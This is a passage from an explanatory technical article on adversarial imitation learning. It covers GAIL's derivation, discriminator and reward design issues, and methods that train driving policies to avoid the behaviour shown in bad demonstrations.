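# Learning from negative demonstrations in adversarial imitation learning

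## Imitation learning and the use of bad examples

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns a behaviour from recordings of someone performing it. Each recording is called a demonstration, and the person or program that supplies it is called the demonstrator, or expert. The approach suits tasks that people can do but cannot easily write down as code, such as driving, one of its oldest applications. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, count Carnegie Mellon University's ALVINN project, from the late 1980s, among the field's early successes. ALVINN's neural network, which had a 30 by 32 input and one hidden layer of five units, drove a vehicle across North America.

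An imitation learner normally copies whatever its demonstrators do. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) notes that demonstrators' errors can pass into the learned behaviour. Suppose an engineer has recordings of a careful driver, who keeps a distance and stops at red lights, and a reckless one, who tailgates and runs red lights. The usual practice is to train only on the careful driver's recordings and discard the rest. The alternative is to keep the reckless driver's recordings as negative demonstrations, which are examples labelled as behaviour to avoid, and train the car to imitate the careful driver and act unlike the reckless one.

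### States, actions and policies

Researchers model a task like driving as a Markov decision process. At each time step the car is in some state $s$ (its position and speed, the cars around it, the colour of the light) and takes an action $a$, such as braking. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one drive. The process also has a reward $r(s,a)$, which measures how good each action is in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Discounting multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less.

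Reinforcement learning searches, usually by trial and error, for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Someone must first write the reward, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives two reasons to avoid this: exploration may be costly or unsafe, and an optimiser can exploit a badly chosen reward in ways its designer never intended. For example, a car rewarded for short journey times will learn to speed. Imitation learning uses demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward.

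An agent can learn from recorded demonstrations in two classical ways. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to make the demonstrator's actions likely in the recorded states, by minimising the average of $-\log \pi(a|s)$ over the recorded state-action pairs. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's choices, then trains a policy on it with reinforcement learning. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the first as learning "how" the demonstrator acts and the second as learning "why".

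Behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning each have a known weakness. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a cloned policy drifts. One small mistake takes the car into a state that the recordings lack, so the policy has no basis for its next action and its behaviour diverges further. The problem with inverse reinforcement learning is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well.

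### How often a driver does what

Cloning compares actions one state at a time. A fuller comparison of two drivers also takes in which states each of them ends up in, and the tool for this is the occupancy measure:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a \mid \pi).$$

The occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of the drive that the policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps discounted. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares sum to 1, so $\rho_\pi$ is a probability distribution.

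In a small example that can be worked by hand, a car drives on a motorway and only the gap to the car in front matters. The state is *far* or *near*, the action is *ease off* or *accelerate*, and every drive begins far. Accelerating always leaves the car near at the next step. Easing off, from either state, leaves it far with probability 3/4 and near with probability 1/4, because the car in front sometimes brakes. The careful driver always eases off, the reckless driver always accelerates, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.8$.

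Step 0 then has weight $1-\gamma = 0.2$, and all later steps together have the other 0.8. The careful driver is near with probability 0.25 at every later step, which gives an occupancy of $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$ for *near* and leaves 0.8 for *far*. The reckless driver is near at every step after the first, so the figures swap. Writing $\rho_G$ for the good demonstrator and $\rho_B$ for the bad one:

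| State and action | $\rho_G$ (careful) | $\rho_B$ (reckless) |
|---|---|---|
| far, ease off | 0.8 | 0 |
| far, accelerate | 0 | 0.2 |
| near, ease off | 0.2 | 0 |
| near, accelerate | 0 | 0.8 |

The Bellman flow equation gives the same numbers. It sets the occupancy of a state equal to $1-\gamma$ times the chance of starting there, plus $\gamma$ times the chance of arriving there from wherever the car was before. For the careful driver, the occupancy of *near* is $0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$.

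Occupancy measures are useful to an imitation learner for two reasons. First, they determine the policy, because dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives $\pi(a|s)$. A car that reproduces $\rho_G$ therefore reproduces the careful driver's choices in every state that driver visits. Second, they determine the policy's discounted sum of rewards. If the reward is 1 for being far and −1 for being near, the careful driver averages $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives a discounted sum of 3 for the whole drive. The reckless driver's sum is −3.

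### Two measures of distance

Training towards one driver and away from another requires a measure of how far apart two occupancy measures lie. Such a measure is a divergence. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the motorway example, if we count only the states, the careful driver's distribution over far and near is (0.8, 0.2) and the reckless driver's is (0.2, 0.8). With natural logarithms, the divergence is $0.8\log 4 + 0.2\log\tfrac14 = 0.6\log 4 \approx 0.83$. Swapping the two distributions generally changes the result, but here it doesn't because their probabilities mirror each other.

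The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$, and is the same whichever comes first:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

For the two drivers' states $M$ is (0.5, 0.5), and the JS divergence comes to $0.8\log 1.6 + 0.2\log 0.4 \approx 0.19$.

The two measures behave differently once actions are included. The careful driver never accelerates, so $\rho_G$ is zero on pairs where $\rho_B$ is not. The ratio inside the logarithm then divides by zero, and the KL divergence is infinite. If the careful driver accelerated occasionally, with an occupancy of one in a million on each of those pairs, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_B\,\|\,\rho_G)$ would be about 13.3, and it would keep increasing as that occupancy shrank. The JS divergence is never more than $\log 2$. Since $M$ is at least half of $P$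 everywhere, $P/M$ never exceeds 2, so the average of its logarithm never exceeds $\log 2$; the same holds for $Q$. The two drivers share no state-action pair, so their JS divergence is exactly $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. This difference is a technical detail for a learner trained only to get closer to a demonstrator, but it matters in practice when training rewards distance from a bad demonstrator, because with KL that reward can grow without limit.

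### Bad in different ways

Imperfect demonstrations that are noisy attempts at the right behavior, such as a nervous beginner wobbling within the lane, are still worth copying to some degree. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) describes the common approach as reducing their weight based on their estimated quality. The weighting seems to matter. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, a dissertation on tutoring systems and clinical care, Islam (2026) found that adding suboptimal trajectories without ranking them by quality made the learned policies worse, while adding ranked ones helped.

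Failures are attempts that miss their goal, such as a parking manoeuvre that ends against the kerb. In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) had a robot deliberately avoid repeating such attempts. But a failure still gives information about where the person was aiming. According to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), Grollman and Billard's method needed somebody to sort the failures by hand into those that overshot the goal and those that fell short.

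A reckless driver may arrive early and have excellent control of the car, but he has the wrong aim. In *SafeMIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) define a "non-preferred" trajectory as one that earns a high return but breaks a safety constraint, as when a car runs a red light. In *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025) give the examples of unsafe lane changes and unsafe medical treatment plans, and object to methods that still imitate such data at a reduced weight. A car trained to imitate reckless driving at one-tenth weight still runs some red lights. This is also the hardest kind of bad example to use well, since a skilled reckless driver does most things the same way as a careful one.

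### Discarding bad data and avoiding what it shows

Reducing the reckless driver's weight to zero means the car learns only from careful driving. But careful drivers seldom get into danger, so their recordings contain little of it. In the motorway example, the pair *near, accelerate* never appears in the careful driver's data. This could mean that accelerating there is dangerous, or that the situation never arose, just as the careful driver may never have crossed a certain bridge. Distinguishing these explanations requires more than good data, such as a recording of the reckless driver.

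In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving policy at the self-driving company Waymo on 30 million examples of expert driving, equivalent to about 60 days of driving, none of which included a real collision. With pure imitation, the policy would get stuck behind, or hit, a car parked at the side of a narrow street when it could have edged past. To supply the missing bad examples, they shifted the car by up to half a metre in the middle of recorded trajectories and turned its heading by up to 60 degrees. They let some of the new paths run into other cars or off the road, and added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

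That remedy involves no bad demonstrator, which raises a fair objection to using one. If an engineer can write a penalty for collisions, recordings of reckless driving seem unnecessary. *The Case for Negative Data* (Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) argues that such rules are hard to specify because the risk depends on what other road users will do. Collisions are about the easiest case. Cutting in too sharply is much harder to put into a formula, and recording examples of it is much easier than writing that formula.

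*Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that unsafe trajectories can lie close to an expert's path. From a library of 16,000 candidates, the researchers selected trajectories that stayed, on average, between 0.3 and 1 metre from the expert's path but scored zero on a driving benchmark's safety evaluation. At least one existed for 85.8% of their training samples. A planner trained to avoid these trajectories scored 4.1% higher in relative terms than the strongest comparable system on a set of difficult scenes, and 93.3 against 92.9 on routine ones. These margins are modest, and the systems compared may differ in other respects too.

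Patrikar and colleagues ran a more direct comparison, though they tested a model that judges driving rather than one that drives. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, sorted 1,275 pairs of scene and proposed action into unsafe, merely safe, and reasonable, meaning what a sensible driver would do. When the model could look up similar cases from both ordinary driving and crash reports, it recognised 53% of the reasonable actions. Without the crash reports, it recognised 27% of them and called 41% unsafe. The bad examples thus made the model less overcautious, but they also reduced the share of unsafe actions it caught from 68% to 50%. Many of those errors arose when the collection held no crash resembling the scene, and the model seems to have treated the lack of a match as a sign of safety.

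### What a negative label leaves open

Negative labels are easy to obtain. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson point out that people learn to drive by trial and error, which produces many failed drives, and that marking a drive as a success or a failure is straightforward even when nobody could write the reward function. Earlier methods had filtered out failed drives as noise. They also note that failures are difficult to use because the whole trajectory may have been wrong, or everything except one thing may have been right.

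A ten-minute drive recorded ten times a second yields 6,000 state-action pairs. Running a red light takes perhaps three seconds, or 30 pairs, but a single label on the drive marks the other 5,970 as bad too. Islam observes that a failed trajectory often consists of correct behaviour with one local error, and that penalising every step equally discards the correct parts and adds noise to training. Comparison with a good demonstrator recovers some of the missing information, because steps that both drivers take are probably harmless. However, the reckless driver may also take a different road home, and the label does not distinguish that difference from running the red light.

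The label also doesn't give the right action. On the two-state motorway, ruling out *accelerate* leaves only *ease off*, but a real car has a continuous range of steering and braking, and most ways of driving unlike the reckless driver are also bad. Patrikar and colleagues note that a car that stays parked is the safest of all but is useless as a driver. The careful driver's recordings show what to do, but they contain few examples of the situations where the car most needs guidance, because an expert who never makes mistakes never demonstrates how to recover from them. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in simulation by letting half-trained agents drive until they crash, while an expert program labels every state along the way with the action it would have taken. This method requires an expert that can choose an action in any state the car reaches, which a fixed set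 of recordings from two drivers doesn't provide.

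## How generative adversarial imitation learning copies an expert

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until its occupancy measure matches a good demonstrator's. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, and the policy earns more reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) took this structure from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network generates images and another classifies images as generated or real. Teaching a learner to avoid a bad demonstrator requires changing GAIL's objective, and the derivation of that objective shows which parts can change.

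### From costs to occupancy measures

The derivation starts from inverse reinforcement learning, which Ho and Ermon write in terms of costs, or negative rewards. For a cost function $c(s,a)$, let $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]$ be its average over $\rho_\pi$ and $\mathbb{E}_G[c]$ its average over $\rho_G$. (They use discounted sums, which are larger by the constant factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.) Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning solves

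$$\max_c\ \Big(\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - H(\pi)\Big) - \mathbb{E}_G[c].$$

Here $H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[-\log \pi(a|s)]$ is the causal entropy, the average randomness of the policy's action choices. The inner minimisation finds the best policy for a given cost, with a bonus for randomness. The outer maximisation finds a cost that is low for the demonstrator and high for other policies. Without the entropy term, a cost of zero everywhere would be a solution for any demonstrator.

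A cost function that can take any value on any pair will overfit a small set of recordings. Ho and Ermon therefore subtract a convex penalty $\psi(c)$, the cost regulariser:

$$\max_c\ \min_\pi\ -\psi(c) - H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - \mathbb{E}_G[c].$$

The classical procedure solves this for $c$, then runs reinforcement learning on $c$ to get a policy. Ho and Ermon proved in three steps that a single minimisation gives the same policy.

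1. Write the difference in cost as $\sum_{s,a}(\rho_\pi - \rho_G)\,c$. Since an occupancy measure determines its policy, minimising over policies is the same as minimising over occupancy measures.
2. Swap the maximum and the minimum. This is legitimate because the expression is convex in $\rho_\pi$ and concave in $c$, and because the Bellman flow equations are linear, which makes the set of valid occupancy measures convex.
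3. Solve the maximisation over $c$, which is now on the inside. Its value depends only on the gap between the two occupancy measures:

$$\psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_G) = \max_c\ \sum_{s,a}(\rho_\pi - \rho_G)\,c - \psi(c).$$

The function $\psi^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\psi$. The policy that results from learning a cost and then optimising it is therefore

$$\arg\min_\pi\ \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_G) - H(\pi).$$

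The cost function no longer appears, so a designer can train the policy directly to minimize the difference between $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_G$. The choice of $\psi$ determines how to measure that difference.

### The regulariser that produces a discriminator

If $\psi$ is constant, nothing limits the cost, and any gap on any pair makes $\psi^*$ infinite, so the policy must match $\rho_G$ exactly. With only a few recordings, most pairs in a large environment have a count of zero, and the learner would have to avoid all of them. Older apprenticeship-learning methods instead allowed only costs that are weighted sums of a few hand-picked features. Those methods scale to large problems, but they can fail to copy a demonstrator whose behaviour no such sum explains.

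Ho and Ermon's regulariser allows any cost function that is negative everywhere, and averages a penalty over the demonstrator's pairs:

$$\psi_{GA}(c) = \mathbb{E}_G\big[-c - \log(1-e^{c})\big].$$

The penalty on a pair is lowest, at about 1.39, when the pair's cost is $-\log 2$. It rises to 4.6 when the cost is −0.01, so a cost function that assigns high costs to the demonstrator's behaviour receives a large penalty.

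Since $c$ is negative, it can be written as $c = \log D$ with $D$ between 0 and 1. Each pair then contributes to $\psi^*$ the amount

$$(\rho_\pi-\rho_G)\log D + \rho_G\big[\log D + \log(1-D)\big] = \rho_\pi \log D + \rho_G\log(1-D).$$

The right-hand side is the standard training objective of a classifier that separates two sources of data, where $D(s,a)$ is the probability that a pair came from the learner. The inner maximisation over costs has become the training of a discriminator, and the full GAIL objective is

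$$\min_\pi\ \max_D\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_G[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how strongly training favours random action choices.

The best discriminator for a fixed policy follows from setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero at each pair. This gives $\rho_\pi/D = \rho_G/(1-D)$, and so

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)+\rho_G(s,a)}.$$

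Substituting $D^*$ into the objective turns the first two terms into $2\,\mathrm{JS}(\rho_\pi,\rho_G) - 2\log 2$. So with a perfect discriminator, GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between learner and demonstrator.

### The training loop

In practice both the policy and the discriminator are neural networks, and training alternates between them:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its state-action pairs.
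2. Update the discriminator with a gradient step that raises $\log D$ on the learner's pairs and $\log(1-D)$ on the demonstrator's.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward $-\log D(s,a)$.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on these rewards, and return to step 1.

An image generator can get its gradient directly through the discriminator, but a driving policy's actions take effect through a road and other cars whose equations are unknown, so GAIL uses the discriminator's output as a reward instead. For step 4, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy and so protects it from noisy gradients.

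Suppose the learner on the two-state motorway starts with a policy that eases off or accelerates at random. It is then *near* with probability 5/8 at every step after the first, and each of the four state-action pairs has an occupancy of 0.25. The careful driver's occupancy for *far, ease off* is 0.8, so the best discriminator gives that pair $D = 0.25/1.05 \approx 0.24$ and a reward of 1.44. The careful driver never accelerates, so both accelerating pairs have $D = 1$ and a reward of 0. Reinforcement learning therefore makes easing off more likely.

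Once the learner matches the careful driver, *far, ease off* has $D = 0.8/1.6 = 0.5$ and a reward of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The reward for the correct action has halved even though the JS divergence has fallen from 0.25 to 0. A GAIL reward depends on how often the learner currently visits a state-action pair compared with the demonstrator, so it changes as the learner improves.

Neither set of data now contains the two accelerating pairs, so $D^*$ for those pairs is zero divided by zero. A discriminator trained only on fresh data can forget that accelerating was wrong. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which applies adversarial training to language models, counters this forgetting by mixing older samples from the model with recent ones.

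### The original experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure run. They trained expert policies on each task's true cost function and recorded demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. The table gives average scores (higher is better) on the six harder tasks with the smallest set of demonstrations they tried.

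| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4463 | −494 | 4516 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3571 | 51 | 3614 |
| Walker | 4 | 6717 | 32 | 4878 |
| Ant | 4 | 4228 | 1612 | 3187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9575 | 1397 | 10201 |
| Reacher | 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | −67.2 |

GAIL matched or nearly matched the expert where cloning mostly failed. The exception was Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target. Cloning did better there, and adding an entropy bonus only improved GAIL's score to −32.4. Ho and Ermon set the bonus's weight, $\lambda$, to zero on every other task. Cloning narrowed the gap when it had more demonstrations, scoring 3384 on Hopper and 3719 on HalfCheetah with 25.

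The comparison favours GAIL in one respect, because Ho and Ermon shortened the demonstrations to one time step in twenty to make the tasks harder. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it gets the full trajectories. Unlike cloning, GAIL also needs a lot of practice. Ho and Ermon's runs used 25 million state-action pairs on tasks such as Hopper and 75 million on Humanoid. Kostrikov and colleagues cut the number of interactions about tenfold on average by training on stored as well as new experience, but even that many would be hard to collect with a physical robot or a car on a public road.

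Researchers still use the basic method. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trains a discriminator on eight properties of a chatbot's answers, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length, and rewards answers that resemble human ones.

### A discriminator that becomes accurate too early

GAIL can fail even when every demonstration is good. Suppose the motorway learner starts by always accelerating. It shares no state-action pair with the careful driver, so the best discriminator gives $D = 1$ everywhere the learner goes, and every action earns zero. This reward is correct, but it doesn't show which change would help. The problem is more likely in real tasks because positions and speeds are continuous, so two recordings almost never contain exactly the same pair. A flexible enough classifier can then separate a few hundred demonstrator pairs from everything else by memorising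 them.

The usual remedy is to weaken the discriminator. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, varying over 50 design choices. Explicitly regularising the discriminator made little or no difference on the four easiest tasks, but it mattered on Humanoid and on tasks with a simulated five-fingered hand. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input, was the best method overall. Dropout and weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning, came close. Without such constraints inside the network, the discriminator did best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.

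Orsini and colleagues found that initialising the policy with behavioural cloning helped very little overall on most tasks, although Ho and Ermon had expected it to speed up learning considerably. The cloned policy usually deteriorated quickly because its first updates came from an untrained discriminator and an untrained value estimate. *Right in the Right Way* avoids part of this problem by training the discriminator alone for 20 steps before the first policy update.

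A discriminator can also be too weak, and the training statistics can still look good. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) reports a GAIL run on a simulated game played with a peg and a ball, in which the researchers froze the discriminator depending on its accuracy. Its accuracy stayed between 55% and 60% and its loss near 0.68, close to the 50% and 0.69 expected when the policy matches the expert perfectly, but the policy played badly. The researchers probed the discriminator and found that it had learned to treat closeness to the ball as a sign of expert play. It received only single moments of the game as input, so it couldn't assess movement over time. An output near one half can therefore mean either that the learner matches the demonstrator or that the discriminator is missing important differences between them.

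### Successful episodes labelled as fakes

GAIL already trains on negative examples of a kind, since every state-action pair the learner produces goes into the discriminator's "learner" class. That label records where the behaviour came from, not its quality. Early in training the difference hardly matters because the learner does almost everything wrong. Later, the learner completes the task, and the discriminator must still separate its successes from the demonstrator's. The discriminator's output would settle at one half with unlimited data, but with a limited set of demonstrations it can keep using accidental features of the recordings to tell the two apart. Successful episodes may then receive as little reward as failed ones.

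Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured the damage in BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the yellow key". They adapted GAIL so that the discriminator classified whole episodes, then ran a diagnostic version that used the environment's true success signal to remove the learner's successful episodes from the discriminator's training data. The learner was not given that signal. The table shows success rates with about 2,000 to 5,500 demonstrations, depending on the task, which is 1/64 of the number behavioural cloning needs to exceed 99% success.

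| Task | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | GAIL, successes removed | Mismatched instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 67.3% | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 65.2% | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Put one object next to another | 26.8% | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |

Removing the successes changed only the discriminator's data, so the mislabelled episodes must have caused most of GAIL's failures on the first two tasks. They caused only some of the failures on the third, where the filtered version reached just 97.4% even with all the demonstrations.

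The last column shows a remedy that needs no success signal. Żołna and colleagues paired each of the learner's episodes with a randomly chosen wrong instruction before showing it to the discriminator. An episode that ends at the yellow key is almost certainly a failure at "go to the red ball", whether the learner or the expert produced it. They also added a second discriminator that learned to recognise finished demonstrations. Swapping instructions requires many possible goals, so there is no obvious wrong instruction to use when a car only has to drive carefully.

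*Right in the Right Way* does the reverse and trains its discriminator only on model outputs that pass an automatic correctness check. The two approaches are compatible because the discriminator has a different job in each. In BabyAI, it is the only source of information about success. In the language-model work, the checker already determines correctness, so the discriminator only has to distinguish correct answers that resemble human ones from those that don't.

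### Turning the discriminator's output into a reward

The reward $-\log D$ is one of several options. Two later methods, AIRL and FAIRL, use different functions of the log-ratio $\ell = \log(\rho_G/\rho_\pi)$, which equals $\log\big((1-D)/D\big)$ when the discriminator is perfect. Each function corresponds to a different divergence. The table applies these rewards to the motorway learner that starts at random.

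| Reward | Divergence minimised | Far, ease off ($D=0.24$) | Near, ease off ($D=0.56$) | Near, accelerate ($D=1$) | Any visited pair after matching ($D=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log D$ (GAIL) | JS | 1.44 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.69 |
| $\ell$ (AIRL) | $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\Vert\,\rho_G)$ | 1.16 | −0.22 | $-\infty$ | 0 |
| $-\ell e^{\ell}$ (FAIRL) | $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_G\,\Vert\,\rho_\pi)$ | −3.72 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
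| $\log(1-D)$ | no standard name | −0.27 | −0.81 | $-\infty$ | −0.69 |

AIRL's penalty for actions the demonstrator never takes has no limit, because the KL divergence is unbounded. FAIRL heavily penalises pairs that the demonstrator visits much more often than the learner, and its exponential term can grow very large. FAIRL did much worse than the others in tests by Orsini and colleagues. AIRL's reward worked best with demonstrations from trained programs, while $-\log D$ worked best with human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the bounded JS divergence penalises the learner less when it cannot match a person exactly, although they had human data for only two tasks.

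The sign of the reward also matters in tasks that can end early. GAIL's reward is never negative, so extra steps never lower the total. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with three states, which we can call home, a junction and the office. The demonstrator drives from home to the junction to the office. The learner reaches the junction, returns home, and then makes the same trip. The best discriminator between the two drives gives home-to-junction a reward of $\log 2 = 0.69$, junction-to-office $\log 3 = 1.10$ and the return home 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the direct trip earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, so reinforcement learning will favor the detour.

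A reward that is always negative, such as $\log(1-D)$, encourages the opposite fault. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects survival bias and termination bias. To fix them, Kostrikov and colleagues add an artificial state after the end of every episode and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. Ending the drive then earns a high reward if the demonstrator also ended it there.

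This bias may explain some of GAIL's early success on Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid. In these tasks an episode ends when the robot falls, so a reward for lasting longer helps even if it carries no information about the demonstrator. Orsini and colleagues found that, without the artificial end state, $-\log D$ did much better than the alternatives on tasks of this kind, but the advantage disappeared once they added that state. HalfCheetah is better evidence for imitation, since its episodes all have the same length.

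### Damping the oscillation

Even with a suitable reward, GAIL's performance often swings up and down during training. Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, analysed this with control theory, treating training as a system that changes continuously over time. The discriminator changes at the rate

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \frac{\rho_\pi}{D} - \frac{\rho_G}{1-D},$$

and the probability of each action falls if it costs more than the policy's average action in that state. The desired end point is a policy equal to the demonstrator's with $D = 1/2$ everywhere. Training can settle there only if both rates of change are zero.

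The discriminator's rate of change is zero at that point, but the policy's generally isn't when $\lambda$ is above zero. With $D = 1/2$ everywhere, the discriminator's part of the cost is the same for every action. The entropy bonus still differs, because some actions lead to states where the demonstrator behaves more randomly, and the policy drifts towards them. Luo and colleagues conclude that GAIL cannot converge to the demonstrator's policy, even with unlimited data. However, their own corollary shows that the drift vanishes when $\lambda = 0$, the setting Ho and Ermon used on eight of their nine tasks. The drift therefore can't be the whole explanation for unstable training.

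The equations also suggest why training oscillates. When the policy takes an action more often, $D$ rises for that action, which then makes the policy take it less often. Two quantities linked like this tend to overshoot and circle around their resting point. Luo and colleagues damp the oscillation by subtracting $\tfrac{k}{2}(D-\tfrac12)^2$ from the discriminator's objective, which pulls its output towards one half. They proved that training converges to the desired point if it starts close enough, but only in a simplified one-step setting and with a second correction applied to the policy. That correction requires the demonstrator's action probabilities, which the learner is trying to find, so the practical version omits it and has no convergence guarantee.

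The penalty still works well in experiments. On Ant, the average score rose from 2087 to 2411, against the expert's 2408, and its standard deviation fell from 187 to 21. Adding the penalty to Discriminator-Actor-Critic, with four demonstrations, made training converge five times faster on Hopper and shrank the oscillations on Ant by a factor of about ten. Results on five Atari games were less consistent. The score on Q\*bert rose from −7 to 429, against the expert's 599, but the score on Seaquest fell slightly, from 1474 to 1389.

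### Searching for a better reward function

The rewards in the table above all came from people working with known formulas. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, searched for one automatically. They began with those four functions and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, combine pairs of them into new candidates, written as code. For each candidate they trained policies on a simplified Space Invaders game and measured how far the resulting behaviour lay from the demonstrator's, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one set of points must move to become the other. The best candidates became parents of the next generation. After 200 candidates and three hours, the winner was

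$$r(\ell) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(\ell)\,\big[\tanh(\ell)+1\big].$$

This function rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape and differs most from GAIL's reward on poor behaviour. At $\ell = -2$, where the learner visits a pair about seven times as often as the demonstrator does, GAIL's reward is 0.127, or 18% of its value at a perfect match. The discovered function gives 0.002, less than 1% of its value at a match. Chirra and colleagues found that near-random behaviour falls in this region, and they attribute part of GAIL's instability to the reward it gives there.

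On the game used for the search, the new function reduced the Wasserstein distance by 20% and raised the normalised return by 12.5% compared with GAIL, the best of the existing methods. It also outperformed the existing functions on most measures across other games and simulated robots, although AIRL did better on Reacher. The advantage over GAIL depended on how the researchers regularised the discriminator. Averaged over three games, the new function scored 0.80 to GAIL's 0.32 with spectral normalisation, but 0.80 to GAIL's 0.85 with no regularisation. A second search on Space Invaders produced functions of similar shape, so the result was probably not due to chance in one run.

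The new function doesn't correspond to any standard divergence, so there is no proof that maximising this reward will make the learner match the demonstrator's behaviour. The function is also always positive, so the survival bias remains. On the drive from home to the office, the reward is 1.01 for the detour and 0.78 for the direct route.

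## Adding a term that pushes the learner away from a bad demonstrator

The most direct way to extend GAIL to a bad demonstrator is to subtract a second divergence from the one it minimises:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathrm{Div}(\rho_\pi,\rho_G)-\alpha\,\mathrm{Div}(\rho_\pi,\rho_B).$$

The objective improves as the learner moves closer to the careful driver and farther from the reckless one. The repulsion weight $\alpha\ge 0$ sets how much moving away from the reckless driver counts, and $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary imitation. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the choice of divergence as central to matching occupancy measures. This choice matters even more when one divergence is subtracted from another, because the difference may have several local minima or no minimum at all. An older method, which compares hand-picked features, avoids part of this difficulty by giving the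 good demonstrations priority.

### Inverse reinforcement learning from failure

Shiarlis and colleagues presented a first version of inverse reinforcement learning from failure (IRLF) at a robotics workshop in 2015 and published the full method in 2016. A designer first lists features of the behaviour that might matter, such as whether the car is near the one in front. The policy's feature counts, $\mu_\pi$, are the expected totals of each feature over a drive. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, a learner that matches a demonstrator's counts earns the same total reward, even if nobody knows the weights. Many policies can share the same counts, so maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning picks the one with the most random action choices.

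IRLF keeps this matching condition for the good demonstrations and adds a reward for differing from the failures. Let $\mu_G$ and $\mu_B$ be the recorded counts, and let $z$ be the gap between the learner's counts and $\mu_B$ when the learner starts from the same states as the failed attempts. Shiarlis and colleagues maximise

$$H(\pi)+\sum_k\theta_k z_k-\frac{1}{2\alpha}\|\theta\|^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mu_\pi=\mu_G,$$

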